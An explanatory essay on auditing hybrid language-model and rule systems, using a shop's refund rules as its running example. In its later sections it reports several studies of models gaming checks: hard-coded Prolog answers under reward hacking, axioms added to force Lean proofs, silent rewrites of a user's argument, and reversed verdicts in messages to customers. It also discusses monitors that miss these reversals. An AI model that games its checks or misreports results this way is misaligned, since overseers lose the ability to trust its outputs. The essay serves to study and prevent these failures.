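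Using extraction and the reasoner instead of having the models answer directly also changed the kind of errors they made. The share of positive verdicts that were right fell from 85.3% to 79.4%, while the share of actual positives found rose from 69.0% to 84.7%. Sadowski and Chudziak recommend the system for screening, where missing a case is worse than flagging one too many. A gate that pays out on a positive verdict needs to avoid false positives, even if it misses more valid cases.

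About half the test cases were positive, so these averages imply that the full system wrongly returned a positive verdict in very roughly 22% of negative cases, compared with 12% for direct answers. The 5% assumed in the refund example is hardly pessimistic by comparison, although a broken grinder may well be easier to recognise than hearsay.

Correct facts don't guarantee a correct verdict either. Sadowski and Chudziak also used the method to diagnose respiratory infections, where it scored an F1 of 0.145, compared with 0.979 for direct answers. The model extracted the symptoms correctly, but the same symptoms fit several illnesses, so no rule about symptoms could determine the diagnosis.

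### Right verdicts from wrong facts

A shop that tests only whether its system reaches the right verdicts can miss false facts. Suppose the 1,000 requests were part of a batch of 10,000, and the other 9,000 were for €200 or less. R1 permits those whatever the model outputs about the item. If the model misjudged 5% of the items throughout the batch, the shop would still find 9,950 correct verdicts out of 10,000, or 99.5%.

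Training can turn this into a systematic fault. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) studied systems in which a neural network maps an input, such as a dashcam image, to a set of concepts, which serve as predicates. Fixed rules then map the concepts to a label, such as "stop" or "go". Training normally corrects only the label, not the network's choice of concepts.

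A reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning concepts that gets the labels right and the concepts wrong. Formally, it is a learned distribution p(C | x) that meets two conditions:

    L(p)  =  the maximum of L over everything the network can learn
    p(C | x)  differs from  p*(G | x)

Here L is the average log-probability that the system gives to the correct labels in the training data, and p*(G | x) is the distribution of the true concepts G. The top line means no further training on the same labels would improve the system, and the bottom line means its concepts still don't match the true ones.

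In their driving example, the car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. If the network reports "red light" whenever it sees a pedestrian, the car still stops whenever it should. More images won't expose the confusion, even if they cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. When someone crosses a street with no red light, the log would read "red light: yes, verdict: stop", which is the right verdict with a false reason.

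The error becomes dangerous when somebody changes the rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The network would misclassify the pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance would apply the new rule correctly and fail to stop for the pedestrian.

They also show how to count the possible confusions. Write β for the rules, which turn concepts into a label, and α for a translation from the true concepts to the reported ones. A translation fits the training data perfectly if

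    β(α(g)) = β(g)   for every combination g of true concepts in the data

If red lights and pedestrians are the only concepts, there are four kinds of scene. The network must label an empty road as empty, because no other label leads to "go". It can give each of the other three scenes any of three labels, since all three labels lead to "stop". That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 translations, of which 26 are shortcuts.

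Labeling the concepts themselves quickly reduces the number of possible translations. If people label the scenes that contain a pedestrian and no red light, and the network learns those labels, nine translations remain. Labeling a second of the three kinds of "stop" scene leaves three translations, and labeling all three kinds leaves only the correct one. With many concepts, this takes a lot of labeling, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

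Extra rules can also help to settle what a concept means. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to read handwritten digits using only their sums as labels. With only 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4, three readings of the digits satisfy every sum, but only one is correct. Their system recognised 41% of the digits when trained on those sums, and 99.5% when 0+2, 0+3 and 0+4 were added. Logic Tensor Networks, a rival design, stayed at 19% with the same extra sums, so rules that allow only one reading don't ensure that a network learns it.

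### Rules whose conditions never come up

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" is satisfied whenever P is false, so a system can satisfy it by never reporting P. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

Takemura and Inoue tested it with a digit classifier trained without any labelled 6s. Its only guidance about 6s was the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, the original is a 6. The network could satisfy this rule by learning what a 6 looks like, or by no longer classifying rotated images as 9s.

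They compared several training methods on the sixes in the test set. With Semantic Loss, which penalises a network during training for breaking the rules, the classifier never reported a rotated six as a 9, but it also recognised none of the sixes. With their own method, it avoided the 9 in only 77.7% of cases but recognised 92.3% of the sixes. Someone who measured only how rarely the rule's condition came up would have preferred the Semantic Loss classifier, even though it recognised no sixes. Their method did worse on another collection of handwritten digits, where it recognised 42.4% of the sixes.

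The shop could face the same problem with a norm that requires the agent to pass a case to the safety team if a customer reports an injury. If the model never flags an injury, the rule never fires and the log shows no violation, just as it would if no customer had been hurt. An auditor can count how often the model flagged each condition and compare that with an outside figure, such as the number of injury claims the shop's insurer received. A dozen claims with no injuries in the log would suggest that the model had missed some.

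Whether a missing fact does harm depends on how the rule is phrased. Sadowski and Chudziak point out that a rule with several joined conditions doesn't fire if one of them is missing, whether the system treats the gap as "false" or as "unknown". R2 is a permission, so if the model misses a defect, the shop keeps the money. Under a prohibition such as "forbid the refund if the customer broke the item", the shop pays the refund if the model misses the breakage. Engines that refuse whatever no rule permits are safer against missed facts, but not against facts the model reports falsely, such as the one that caused the 45 wrong refunds.

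### What carries over to a prompted language model

The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions behind the results on shortcuts, which concern networks trained in a particular way. The results assume that the true concepts determine the label through the rules. Most also assume that the input settles which concepts are present and that the rules give each combination of concepts exactly one label. Many of the theorems further assume that the network can learn any mapping from inputs to concepts and has unlimited data. In the basic setting, the names of the concepts don't affect what the network learns. "Red light" is a name that a programmer gave to one of the network's outputs, and only the stop-or-go training could connect that output to red lights.

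The shop's model, by contrast, learned how people use the word "defective" from a vast amount of text before anyone wrote R2, and nobody trained it on refund verdicts. According to the overview, such pretraining should work partly like labelled concepts and partly like training on several tasks at once, both of which reduce shortcuts. So the theorems don't predict that a prompted model will confuse "defective" with something else, and a count like the 26 above doesn't show whether it will.

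They would come closer to applying if the shop fine-tuned the model on its past refund decisions without checking the items. Training would then reward the model for matching the staff's verdicts. If the staff used to give in to persistent customers, the model could learn to output "defective" when a customer persists.

When several combinations of facts lead to the same verdict, a correct verdict can't show which combination was true, however the model was trained. This is why the shop's 99.5% was no evidence about the grinders.

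Marconato and colleagues also give reasons not to trust pretraining too far. They cite studies in which models that handle both images and text failed to identify basic visual concepts. They also cite a 2025 study in which Stein and colleagues found that language models that write both the concepts and the program for a task can invent poorly grounded symbols and still reach accurate answers. Marconato and colleagues consider this problem analogous to reasoning shortcuts but with a different cause, and they leave open whether large pretrained models have shortcuts in the strict sense.

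### Remedies for false facts

The refund example gives a rough idea of what different checks could achieve. The figures below are calculated from the assumed error rates, not measured.

| Check on "defective" | Refunds paid | Refunds that break the norm | Defective items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model report | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 |
| Two reports must agree, errors independent | about 92 | about 2 (2%) | about 10 |
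| Two reports must agree, errors identical | 140 | 45 (32%) | 5 |
| A person examines every item reported defective | 95 | 0 | 5 |

The shop can require the model to copy the passage it bases each fact on. A simple text search then shows whether the passage occurs in the customer's message, which catches invented evidence. It doesn't show that the passage supports the fact. The customer wrote that the grinder "makes a terrible noise", for example, but some grinders that work properly do too. The quotation still lets a reviewer see at once how weak the evidence is. Sadowski and Chudziak asked for justifications that cite the text in all their extraction runs, so their results can't show how much the requirement helped. They also didn't test whether reviewers who read the justifications found the errors.

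**Repeated or independent extraction.** A second report helps less the more often it repeats the first one's errors. If r is the probability that the second report also calls a sound item defective, given that the first one did, then 45 × r wrong refunds remain. r is 5% if the errors are independent and 100% if they are identical. When the same model is asked again about the same message, r is likely to be close to 100%, as the 70 failed spacecraft reruns by Simpson and colleagues suggest. Those were errors in applying rules. Misreadings of a complaint may vary more, but the shop would have to measure that on items whose condition it knows.

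Sadowski and Chudziak tested something close to a second report by having the models judge paired predicates with opposite meanings, such as "made out of court" and "made in court". Average F1 fell from 79.8% to 74.8%, and they advise against the practice unless tests on the particular model support it. The results are less discouraging for a shop that mainly wants to avoid wrong payments, because the share of positive verdicts that were right rose slightly, from 79.4% to 81.2%. But the share of true positives found dropped from 84.7% to 74.2%, so the shop would turn down more customers with valid claims.

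For trained networks, the 2026 overview describes bears, a method that trains five to ten concept extractors and rewards them for finding different ways to satisfy the rules. Some confuse pedestrians with red lights and others don't, so their average is uncertain about those concepts but not about green lights, on which they agree. The method flags doubtful concepts without correcting them. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several extractors can make the same mistake. A shop that uses prompted models could do something similar by taking its second report from a different company's model or, better, from different evidence, such as a photograph or a technician's note.

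**Human labels.** Because the gate opens only when the model reports a defect, people can stop all 45 wrong refunds by examining the 140 items it reports as defective, instead of all 1,000. They have to examine the grinder itself, because a person who reads only the customer's message has no better evidence than the model had. If 140 inspections are too many, auditors can estimate the error rate from a random sample, but the wrong refunds outside the sample will still go through.

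Far fewer labels may be enough when the uncertainty is about what a concept means in a trained network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a network with four outputs that should stand for the digits 0 to 3, under two rules: the outputs for 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the outputs for 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments of digits to outputs satisfy both rules. If a person confirms which output means 1, two assignments remain, and one more label identifies the correct one. (The paper gives four remaining assignments, which is the count if two outputs may share a digit.) In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments, but in the worst case people must label every ambiguous output.

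That result doesn't help with the 45 refunds. The shop's model may define "defective" correctly and still misjudge a particular grinder. A label for one grinder also gives little information about the next.

**An "unknown" value.** The models in Sadowski and Chudziak's study had to mark each property true or false. A shop can add a third answer, "unknown", that holds the decision until a person has looked at the item. This works only if the model gives that answer in the cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose it answers "unknown" for 100 of the 1,000 requests. If those were a random selection, the hold would prevent only four or five of the 45 wrong refunds, but if they were the doubtful complaints, it might prevent most of them. The evidence from trained networks is discouraging because, according to Marconato and colleagues, they tend to be very confident even about concepts they have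 learned wrongly.

The format of the record can also obscure what the network is unsure about. Suppose a car's network is certain that it must stop but can't tell whether it sees a red light or a pedestrian. A system that stores a separate probability for each will record 50% for both. If it then treats the two as independent, it will calculate a 25% chance that neither is there and the car may go. The overview illustrates this with pairs of handwritten digits and cites a proof that systems which treat concepts as independent usually can't represent such doubts.

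Stopping at every "unknown" would avoid that error but would also delay decisions that don't depend on the missing fact. The rule engine can avoid those delays by evaluating the rules with each possible value of the fact and stopping only if the verdicts differ. A €150 refund would then go through under R1 whatever the state of the item, while a €260 refund without approval would wait until someone had checked the grinder.

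## When the language model writes the program and reports the result

In the refund example, people wrote the rules and the language model judged one fact. In other hybrid systems, the model translates a question or a norm into a formal language, a solver works out what follows, and the model reports the result to the user. This might appeal to a shop with hundreds of pages of policy and nobody to turn them into rules.

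Developers are already trying formalization by machine, usually called "autoformalization", on company policies. *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) trains a small model to turn written policies into formulas, so that a solver can check a chatbot's replies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies autoformalization to the instructions companies give their agents.

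### What a solver's certificate covers

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) divides such a system into formalization, decision and narration. Suppose the shop's manager asks whether the refund rules could ever permit a refund that the norm forbids.

1. Formalization: the model turns the question into a formula. Let a stand for "the amount is above €200", d for "the item is defective" and m for "a manager has approved". The norm forbids a refund if a holds and neither d nor m does. The rules permit one if a is false, or d holds, or m holds. The formula describes a case in which both happen:

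        φ  =  (a AND NOT d AND NOT m)  AND  (NOT a OR d OR m)

2. Decision: a solver searches for values of a, d and m that make φ true. There are none, so it returns "unsatisfiable", which means that the rules never permit a forbidden refund. It also returns a certificate, which is evidence that a separate program can check. For "satisfiable", the certificate is a set of values that make the formula true. For "unsatisfiable", it is a proof or, with a formula this small, a list of all eight combinations showing that each one fails.

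3. Narration: the model writes to the manager, "Your rules never permit a refund that the norm forbids."

Each step must meet its own condition to be faithful. Let φ* be the formula the manager's question requires, D(φ) the correct verdict on φ, and v the verdict the system records. Let ρ be the fixed table that maps each verdict to an answer, and e the conclusion in the model's message.

    formalization    D(φ) = D(φ*)
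    decision         v = D(φ)
    narration        e = ρ(v)

If all three hold, the manager gets the right answer. The certificate establishes only the second, because the program that checks it receives the formula, the verdict and the certificate, but not the manager's question or the model's message.

Suppose R2 in the shop's engine actually permits a refund if the customer *reports* a defect. A careful translation needs a separate letter, r, for the report, and the second half of the formula becomes (NOT a OR r OR m). The solver then finds a counterexample in which a customer reports a defect in a sound item and gets a €260 refund without approval. If the language model uses d for both the defect and the report, the solver instead returns "unsatisfiable" with a valid certificate.

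The condition for formalization also requires only the same verdict, not the same meaning. AWS's misplaced "less than" gives the right verdict on every refund except one of exactly $500. And because the answers are yes or no, the manager still gets the right answer if formalization produces the wrong verdict and narration then reverses it. A run of correct answers is therefore weak evidence that the individual steps work.

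### Programs that contain only the answer

A model can also write a formal program that gives the right result but contains none of the reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and an engine derives what follows. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and training strengthens whatever received the most reward.

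In the most accurate of the settings compared on 375 validation problems, the model could try each problem up to 20 times, stopping at the first program that returned a number. It solved 337 of the problems (89.87%). But only six of the programs (1.60%) counted as structurally valid, meaning that they defined at least one predicate besides the one that returns the answer and contained at least one arithmetic constraint.

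In one problem, Louise needs 60 cakes and has baked half of them. Today she bakes half of what remains, and tomorrow a third of what remains after that. The model worked through this in seven steps of ordinary English, arrived at 10, and then wrote a program with one working line:

    solve(C) :- C = 10.

Prolog ran the program and returned 10, as it would on every replay. All the reasoning was in the English text, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Similarly, an agent at the shop could decide in prose that the customer deserves her money, then write a rule that permits the refund unconditionally. The log would show a real rule firing, and replay would confirm the verdict.

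The reward explains much of this. The basic version gave credit for the right number, some typical features of Prolog syntax and the required layout, so a program that sets C to 10 received about as much reward as one that calculates C. Mellgren and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means the model gets the reward without doing what the designers wanted. When they instead trained the same model, with the same prompt, to imitate reference programs, 66% of its programs were structurally valid, though its accuracy was only 65%.

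The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. The shortest of the four prompts gives a template whose whole program is one line setting X to the "final numeric answer", so a model that followed it would write hollow programs. The most accurate setting used a different prompt, which asked for the intermediate computations in the program, so the model departed from its instructions when it wrote hollow programs there.

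The model dates from 2024 and is much smaller than those companies now deploy, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current models. But a developer who rewards a larger model only for correct verdicts also gives it no incentive to put its reasoning in the program.

### Whether readable programs cost accuracy

Mellgren and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and auditability, but their results support this less strongly than their summary suggests. The table covers 12 of the 24 settings in their main comparison, because each of its six rows gives results for one try and for up to 20. SP-Struct calls for numbered steps and a fixed program layout, SP-Reflect adds an instruction to review the reasoning, and SP-Declare requires a named predicate for every number in the problem. The structural reward is also higher for constraints, extra predicates and resemblance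 to a reference program, and lower for hard-coded answers.

| Prompt and reward | Accuracy, one try | Valid, one try | Accuracy, up to 20 tries | Valid, up to 20 tries | Similarity to reference, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-Struct, basic | 85.33% | 1.07% | 89.87% | 1.60% | 8.27% |
| SP-Struct, structural | 64.27% | 66.93% | 83.73% | 89.60% | 40.00% |
| SP-Reflect, basic | 74.40% | 0.80% | 88.53% | 1.33% | 2.93% |
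| SP-Reflect, structural | 72.00% | 76.27% | 87.73% | 91.47% | 26.13% |
| SP-Declare, basic | 34.40% | 49.60% | 66.93% | 94.67% | 59.73% |
| SP-Declare, structural | 26.27% | 42.40% | 62.40% | 90.40% | 62.67% |

With repeated tries, the SP-Reflect prompt with the structural reward solved 329 of 375 problems. That is eight fewer than the most accurate setting, a difference that could easily be chance. It produced 343 structurally valid programs, while the most accurate setting produced six. SP-Reflect solved only three fewer problems with the structural reward than with the basic one.

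The drop in accuracy to between 62% and 74% that Mellgren and colleagues describe is for SP-Declare, which also scored only 67% with the basic reward, so most of the loss seems to come from the prompt. In the text, they also credit the structural reward with raising SP-Declare's validity from 49.60% to 94.67%, but their table lists both figures under the basic reward, for different numbers of tries.

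The trade-off between solving problems and producing valid programs seems clearer when the model gets only one try. The best setting with the basic reward solves 85% of the problems. With the structural reward, the best setting solves 83% using the shortest prompt, which produces almost no valid programs, and 72% using SP-Reflect, which produces many. Retrying recovers most of the difference but takes more computing.

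However, a program can be structurally valid without deriving its answer from the facts it states. It could state that Louise needs 60 cakes, never use that fact, set the answer to 10 inside a constraint, and still pass. The structural reward is based on the same features that the test counts, so a model trained on it should score well whether or not its programs derive their answers from the stated facts. SP-Reflect's low similarity score, 26.13%, is consistent with programs that skip this reasoning, but it doesn't prove that they do, because a sound program can look quite unlike the reference.

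A better test would be to change a fact and run the program again. If Louise needs 120 cakes, a program that calculates the answer returns 20, while one with a hard-coded answer still returns 10. The shop could test its refund rules the same way, by switching "defective" to "no" and checking that the verdict changes.

Even a program that does the calculation can mislead a reader. In another example, Walter works five days a week, and the model wrote `working_days(Walter, 5)`. Prolog treats a capitalized word as a variable, so this line means that *everyone* works five days a week. The answer is right only because Walter is the only person in the problem. If there were a second worker, the program would assign Walter's hours to that person too. An auditor who doesn't know Prolog would read the line as a fact about Walter.

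### Added premises and altered ones

A model that writes both the premises and the proof can also reach a verdict it otherwise could not by changing what the solver assumes. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) call this formalization gaming in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* and define it by its effect, not by intent. An unfaithful translation counts as gaming if it allows a proof to succeed that would fail under a faithful one.

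One study tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion that may follow from them, contradict them or remain open. The model writes the premises as axioms in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Lean can't check whether the axioms match the English premises.

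Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, even though the researchers tried to provoke it. They told the models which answer to prove, ran every problem in both directions, and in some runs hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure when the required proof wasn't available. When the models could choose which answer to prove, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct.

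A language-model judge examined 124 wrong answers from these runs and found a faithful translation behind 95 of them. A valid proof from faithful axioms can't establish something that doesn't follow, so many of those problems must have been mislabelled or ambiguous, or the judge missed errors. The hint may have had some effect, since the judge found unfaithful translations behind 17 of the 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of the 75 without it.

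Kim and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first wrote the axioms and the statement to prove. In a fresh step, it received that translation with an instruction to leave it unchanged and supply the proof. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. In others, the model added general knowledge (17), invented facts (13) or something that contradicted the existing axioms (12), which allows Lean to accept a proof of any statement.

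GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. On problems where it added an axiom in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.06 attempts in the runs with an addition and 1.31 in the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the design probably encouraged this, because the model could not go back and correct a poor translation.

DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever altered the locked translation. Its errors were in the translation itself. For example, one problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Deriving the conclusion requires another rule that connects a win at a place with a win at the Games held there.

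GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as though it already stated the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and answered "true". The answer key also gives "true", so anyone who scored only the answers would have rated DeepSeek-R1 higher, despite its unfaithful translation.

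An auditor can find an added axiom much more easily than the other fault, by comparing the premises before and after the proof. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026), which describes the translation of a mathematics paper into Lean, requires a similar check for the translation to count as successful. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list must contain only Lean's own three axioms. A program can compile and still fail this check. The shop could store its approved rules and reject any decision made with a different set.

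DeepSeek-R1's altered premise passes that comparison because both versions contain the same mistake. Kim and colleagues' judge, Claude Opus 4.5, missed the medals case. It also accepted a translation that turned a design by Max into a design that Max adores. When the researchers checked 50 of its judgments by hand, they found six errors it had overlooked.

Translations also varied between runs. "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another. In the two-stage setting, only 61% to 72% of problems got the same answer in all three runs. If the shop's model translated the refund policy again for every complaint, two customers with identical grinders could face different rules, and each log entry would still replay correctly under its own version of the policy.

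### What later models change

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are both more than a year old, and translation has improved a good deal since. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) measured how often systems faithfully translate university-level mathematical statements into Lean. GPT-5.2 graded each system's translations of 227 statements and accepted 83% of GPT-6 Astra's, 83% of Claude Opus 5.5's, and 21% of its own. Across the two newer models, 54 translations compiled but failed the grading, and a closer review classed only four of those as translation errors.

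That is a large change, although the reviewers were models and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, helped assess its own work. The researchers had first checked this review against human judgments. The statements also come from mathematics, where words such as "continuous" have settled definitions, unlike "defective".

Their results with an older system show that when developers let a model retry until its program runs, the model can lose the intended statement while fixing errors. A GPT-5.2 agent with access to Lean's error messages produced compiling translations of 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference came from real errors. Lean's feedback accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiling, and nearly half of that gain consisted of translations that failed the test.

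Better models can also depart from the text by improving it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a faulty proof, which factored a polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to write that argument in Lean, but it returned a correct proof, so the successful check was not evidence for the user's argument. They report similar mismatches in OpenAI's announced Navier–Stokes proof, where one estimate in the paper uses four additional derivatives and the related Lean code uses five. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

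Silent corrections are often welcome in mathematics but are riskier with norms. If the shop's policy gives the limit as €20 and the model treats this as a typo and writes 200, the new rule may well be what the manager meant, but nobody with authority has approved it.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran the closest later test on law in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate Texas statutes on transport and on parks and wildlife into logic, translate the logic back into English, and formalize that English again. A formal tool then checked whether the two formal versions were equivalent. With the full repair system, meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the check as in rules that passed, so the check helps reviewers decide where to look.

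Passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the first translation turns "the item is defective" into "the customer reports a defect", the English version will probably repeat the mistake, and so will the second formula. The two formulas will then match, so someone still has to compare the English version with the original norm.

Some norms have no single correct translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) makes this point about ordinary language in general, and the refund limit is an example. Two refunds of €150 on one order break the limit if it applies to the order, but not if it applies to each payment. A better model might flag the ambiguity for clarification, but it can't determine which reading the company chose if the company never chose one.

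Formal guarantees have the same problem. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) proves that its method selects a safe formula from a set of candidates, provided that an oracle is sound. The oracle is a component that judges what follows from a statement in ordinary language. If it is a language model, an auditor has to ask how often it is wrong.

### Rules that people write in advance

The shop's three refund rules avoid most of these problems because people wrote them before any customer complained. The formula for each decision combines these fixed rules with the facts of the case. The model never translates the norm, and if it has no permission to edit the rules, it can't add one to make a proposed refund succeed. It may still supply facts such as "defective", and it can get them wrong.

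People mistranslate too. Kim and colleagues drew part of their list of error types from a 2008 study of 604,000 faulty translations that students made from English into logic. The AWS example with the misplaced "less than" appeared in a published guide. But a mistake in a fixed rule affects every similar case in the same way, and correcting it once corrects all later decisions.

A solver can help reviewers find such mistakes before the system goes live. Suppose two people formalize the limit of "$500 or less" independently, and one writes x ≤ 500 while the other writes x < 500. The shop can ask the solver for an amount that the two rules treat differently:

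    (x <= 500 AND NOT x < 500)  OR  (x < 500 AND NOT x <= 500)

The solver returns x = 500, and someone with no knowledge of logic can look up what the norm requires for exactly $500. The method fails if both people make the same mistake.

Writing rules by hand suits norms that are few and stable and where mistakes have serious consequences, such as payment limits and approval requirements, but it may cost too much for hundreds of pages of policy. Simpson and colleagues compromise by having a model draft the rules and experts approve them. This keeps the main benefit of handwritten rules as long as the approved version is the one that runs. Approval means little if the expert reads only the model's English summary, because the summary is another translation and may not match the rules.

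Huang and Deng similarly argue that once a certificate has confirmed a verdict, a person who checks the verdict again adds nothing and would do better to examine the formalization.

### From the verdict to the customer's message

The remaining step is narration, where the model reports what a verified verdict means. Huang and Deng tested this with five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, all small by current standards, giving each a logical formula and its verified verdict. With nothing in the prompt to mislead them, four of the models reported the right conclusion every time. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, reversed it in 4 of 240 cases (1.7%). Larger models may do better, but Huang and Deng didn't test any.

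At Llama's rate, a shop that sent 1,000 messages would tell about 17 customers the opposite of what the rule layer had decided. The log would be correct in each case, but the customers would never see it.

The obvious precaution is to have a monitor compare the message with the record, but it has to compare the right things. Suppose the rule layer permits a refund, and the model's message restates that verdict and draws a conclusion from it.

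| Message after a "permit" verdict | Compare restated verdict with actual verdict | Compare conclusion with restated verdict | Compare conclusion with actual verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The check permits your refund. We have approved it." | pass | pass | pass |
| "The check permits your refund. We have declined it." | pass | **flag** | **flag** |
| "The check forbids your refund. We have declined it." | **flag** | pass | **flag** |

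Huang and Deng prove that only the comparison in the last column catches every reversed conclusion without raising false alarms. The argument resembles the one about guards that can't see the conversation. A monitor without access to the actual verdict must treat the message in the bottom row as it would a genuine refusal, because the two messages are identical. A monitor that ignores the conclusion can't tell the first message from the second.

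The distinction matters because a company might well check only that its messages quote the rule engine correctly. The models also often reversed correct verdicts when someone tried to mislead them, and a stricter prompt reduced these reversals but did not eliminate them.

Monitoring would also be harder in the shop than in the experiment. Every answer in the experiment ended with the verdict and the conclusion in a fixed format, so a simple program could read them. A message to a customer is ordinary prose, such as "we'd love to help, but let's see what we can do with a voucher", and doesn't list the conclusion separately. The shop would need another language model to read it, and that model could also be wrong.

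The better remedy is to print the verdict directly. A monitor that catches every reversal must derive the correct conclusion from the verdict, and a program that can do that can also put the conclusion in the message. Huang and Deng prove that the two tasks are equivalent, so a program can prevent reversals wherever a monitor could catch all of them. Printing the verdict directly reduces the rate of reversed conclusions to zero and leaves correct conclusions unchanged.

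For the shop, this means four fixed texts, which the rule layer selects without any help from the model:

| Rule that fired | Text the customer receives |
|---|---|
| R1 | "We have approved your refund because it is €200 or less." |
| R2 | "We have approved your refund because our automated system concluded from your message that the item is defective. Nobody has inspected it." |
| R3 | "We have approved your refund because a manager authorised it." |
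| none | "We can't approve this refund yet. It is above €200, no manager has authorised it, and our automated system did not conclude that the item is defective." |

The text for R2 adds that a model judged the item from the customer's words, a fact the original message about the grinder left out. A person can review four sentences once, which nobody could do with thousands of separately written messages. If several rules fire at once, the shop has to decide whether to name one or all of them, and the log should record which text the shop sent.

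Printing works only for the parts of the reply that the verdict determines. The verdict doesn't determine when the customer's money will arrive or whether the shop apologizes for the noise. If the model writes those parts, the shop should keep them visibly separate from the printed decision, because the model's text can still contradict it. The printed text should also include only what the rule layer can establish. R2 establishes that the shop approved the refund, but only the payment service can confirm that the refund was paid.

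## What the log must contain to settle whether a norm was kept

A fixed text tells the customer accurately why the shop approved her refund. An auditor who arrives a year later has a harder job, because he has to work out from the log whether the shop kept its norm. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a log needs for this. They want an audit to end in a verdict with five parts:

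    V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding (either "comply" or "violate"), r is the person or component responsible, and σ is whatever protects the record against tampering. Each part depends on its own condition, and the grinder's log entry meets some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Part | What the grinder's entry supplies |
|---|---|---|
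| Action recoverability | s | the order, the amount and the payment |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | the time, but no earlier attempts |
| Policy checkability | ν | all three facts that the norm mentions |
| Responsibility attribution | r | "agent" and "language model", with no version or chain of instructions |
| Evidence integrity | σ | nothing |

Action recoverability requires a log to record every relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. If the only entry for a refund is "payment tool called", the action is logged but nobody could reconstruct it. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the average share of necessary fields that each entry contains. To calculate the share of actions logged, an auditor needs a count of relevant actions from a source other than the log.

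Lifecycle coverage concerns retries, refusals, approvals and handovers. Suppose the model first classified the grinder as sound, the gate refused the refund, and the agent kept asking until the model answered "defective". The final entry would be identical to the one in the table. Nian and colleagues admit that their measure can't distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that each phase may need explicit start and end markers.

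Policy checkability applies only to "structural" policies, which a program can check against recorded fields. The program returns "comply" for the grinder refund, but this means only that the refund complied if the grinder was defective.

The paper argues that a verdict missing any of the five parts is incomplete or untrustworthy. That seems right, though the paper offers no formal proof that five conditions are enough. A system counts as auditable if it reaches a threshold on each measure. Each operator sets its own thresholds, and the paper gives no guidance on where to set them, so the label "auditable" means little unless the thresholds are reported with it.

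### How one missing field leaves a norm undecidable

Suppose the shop's log records neither approvals nor which rule fired (an entry with R3 would reveal the approval). The log contains a €260 refund for an item that the model classified as sound. The shop kept its norm if a manager approved the refund and broke it if nobody did, but the log entry is the same in both cases.

Any procedure that uses only the log must therefore return the same answer whether a manager approved or nobody did. Since "comply" would be wrong if nobody approved and "violate" would be wrong if a manager did, the only safe answer is "undecidable". Nian and colleagues treat this as a possible outcome of checking a policy, alongside "comply" and "violate".

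The same argument covers every norm that turns on approval. The shop might require that the approver be someone other than the person who asked, that approval come before payment, or that approvals expire after a week. None of these is decidable from this log, and a million more entries in the same format wouldn't help. Nian and colleagues state the result as follows, where F is the set of fields that a policy π requires and L is the log:

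    if some field in F is missing from every entry that could bear on π,
    then π(L) = undecidable

They concede that this isn't a deep result. It follows directly from their definition, which counts a policy as decidable only if the log contains every required field.

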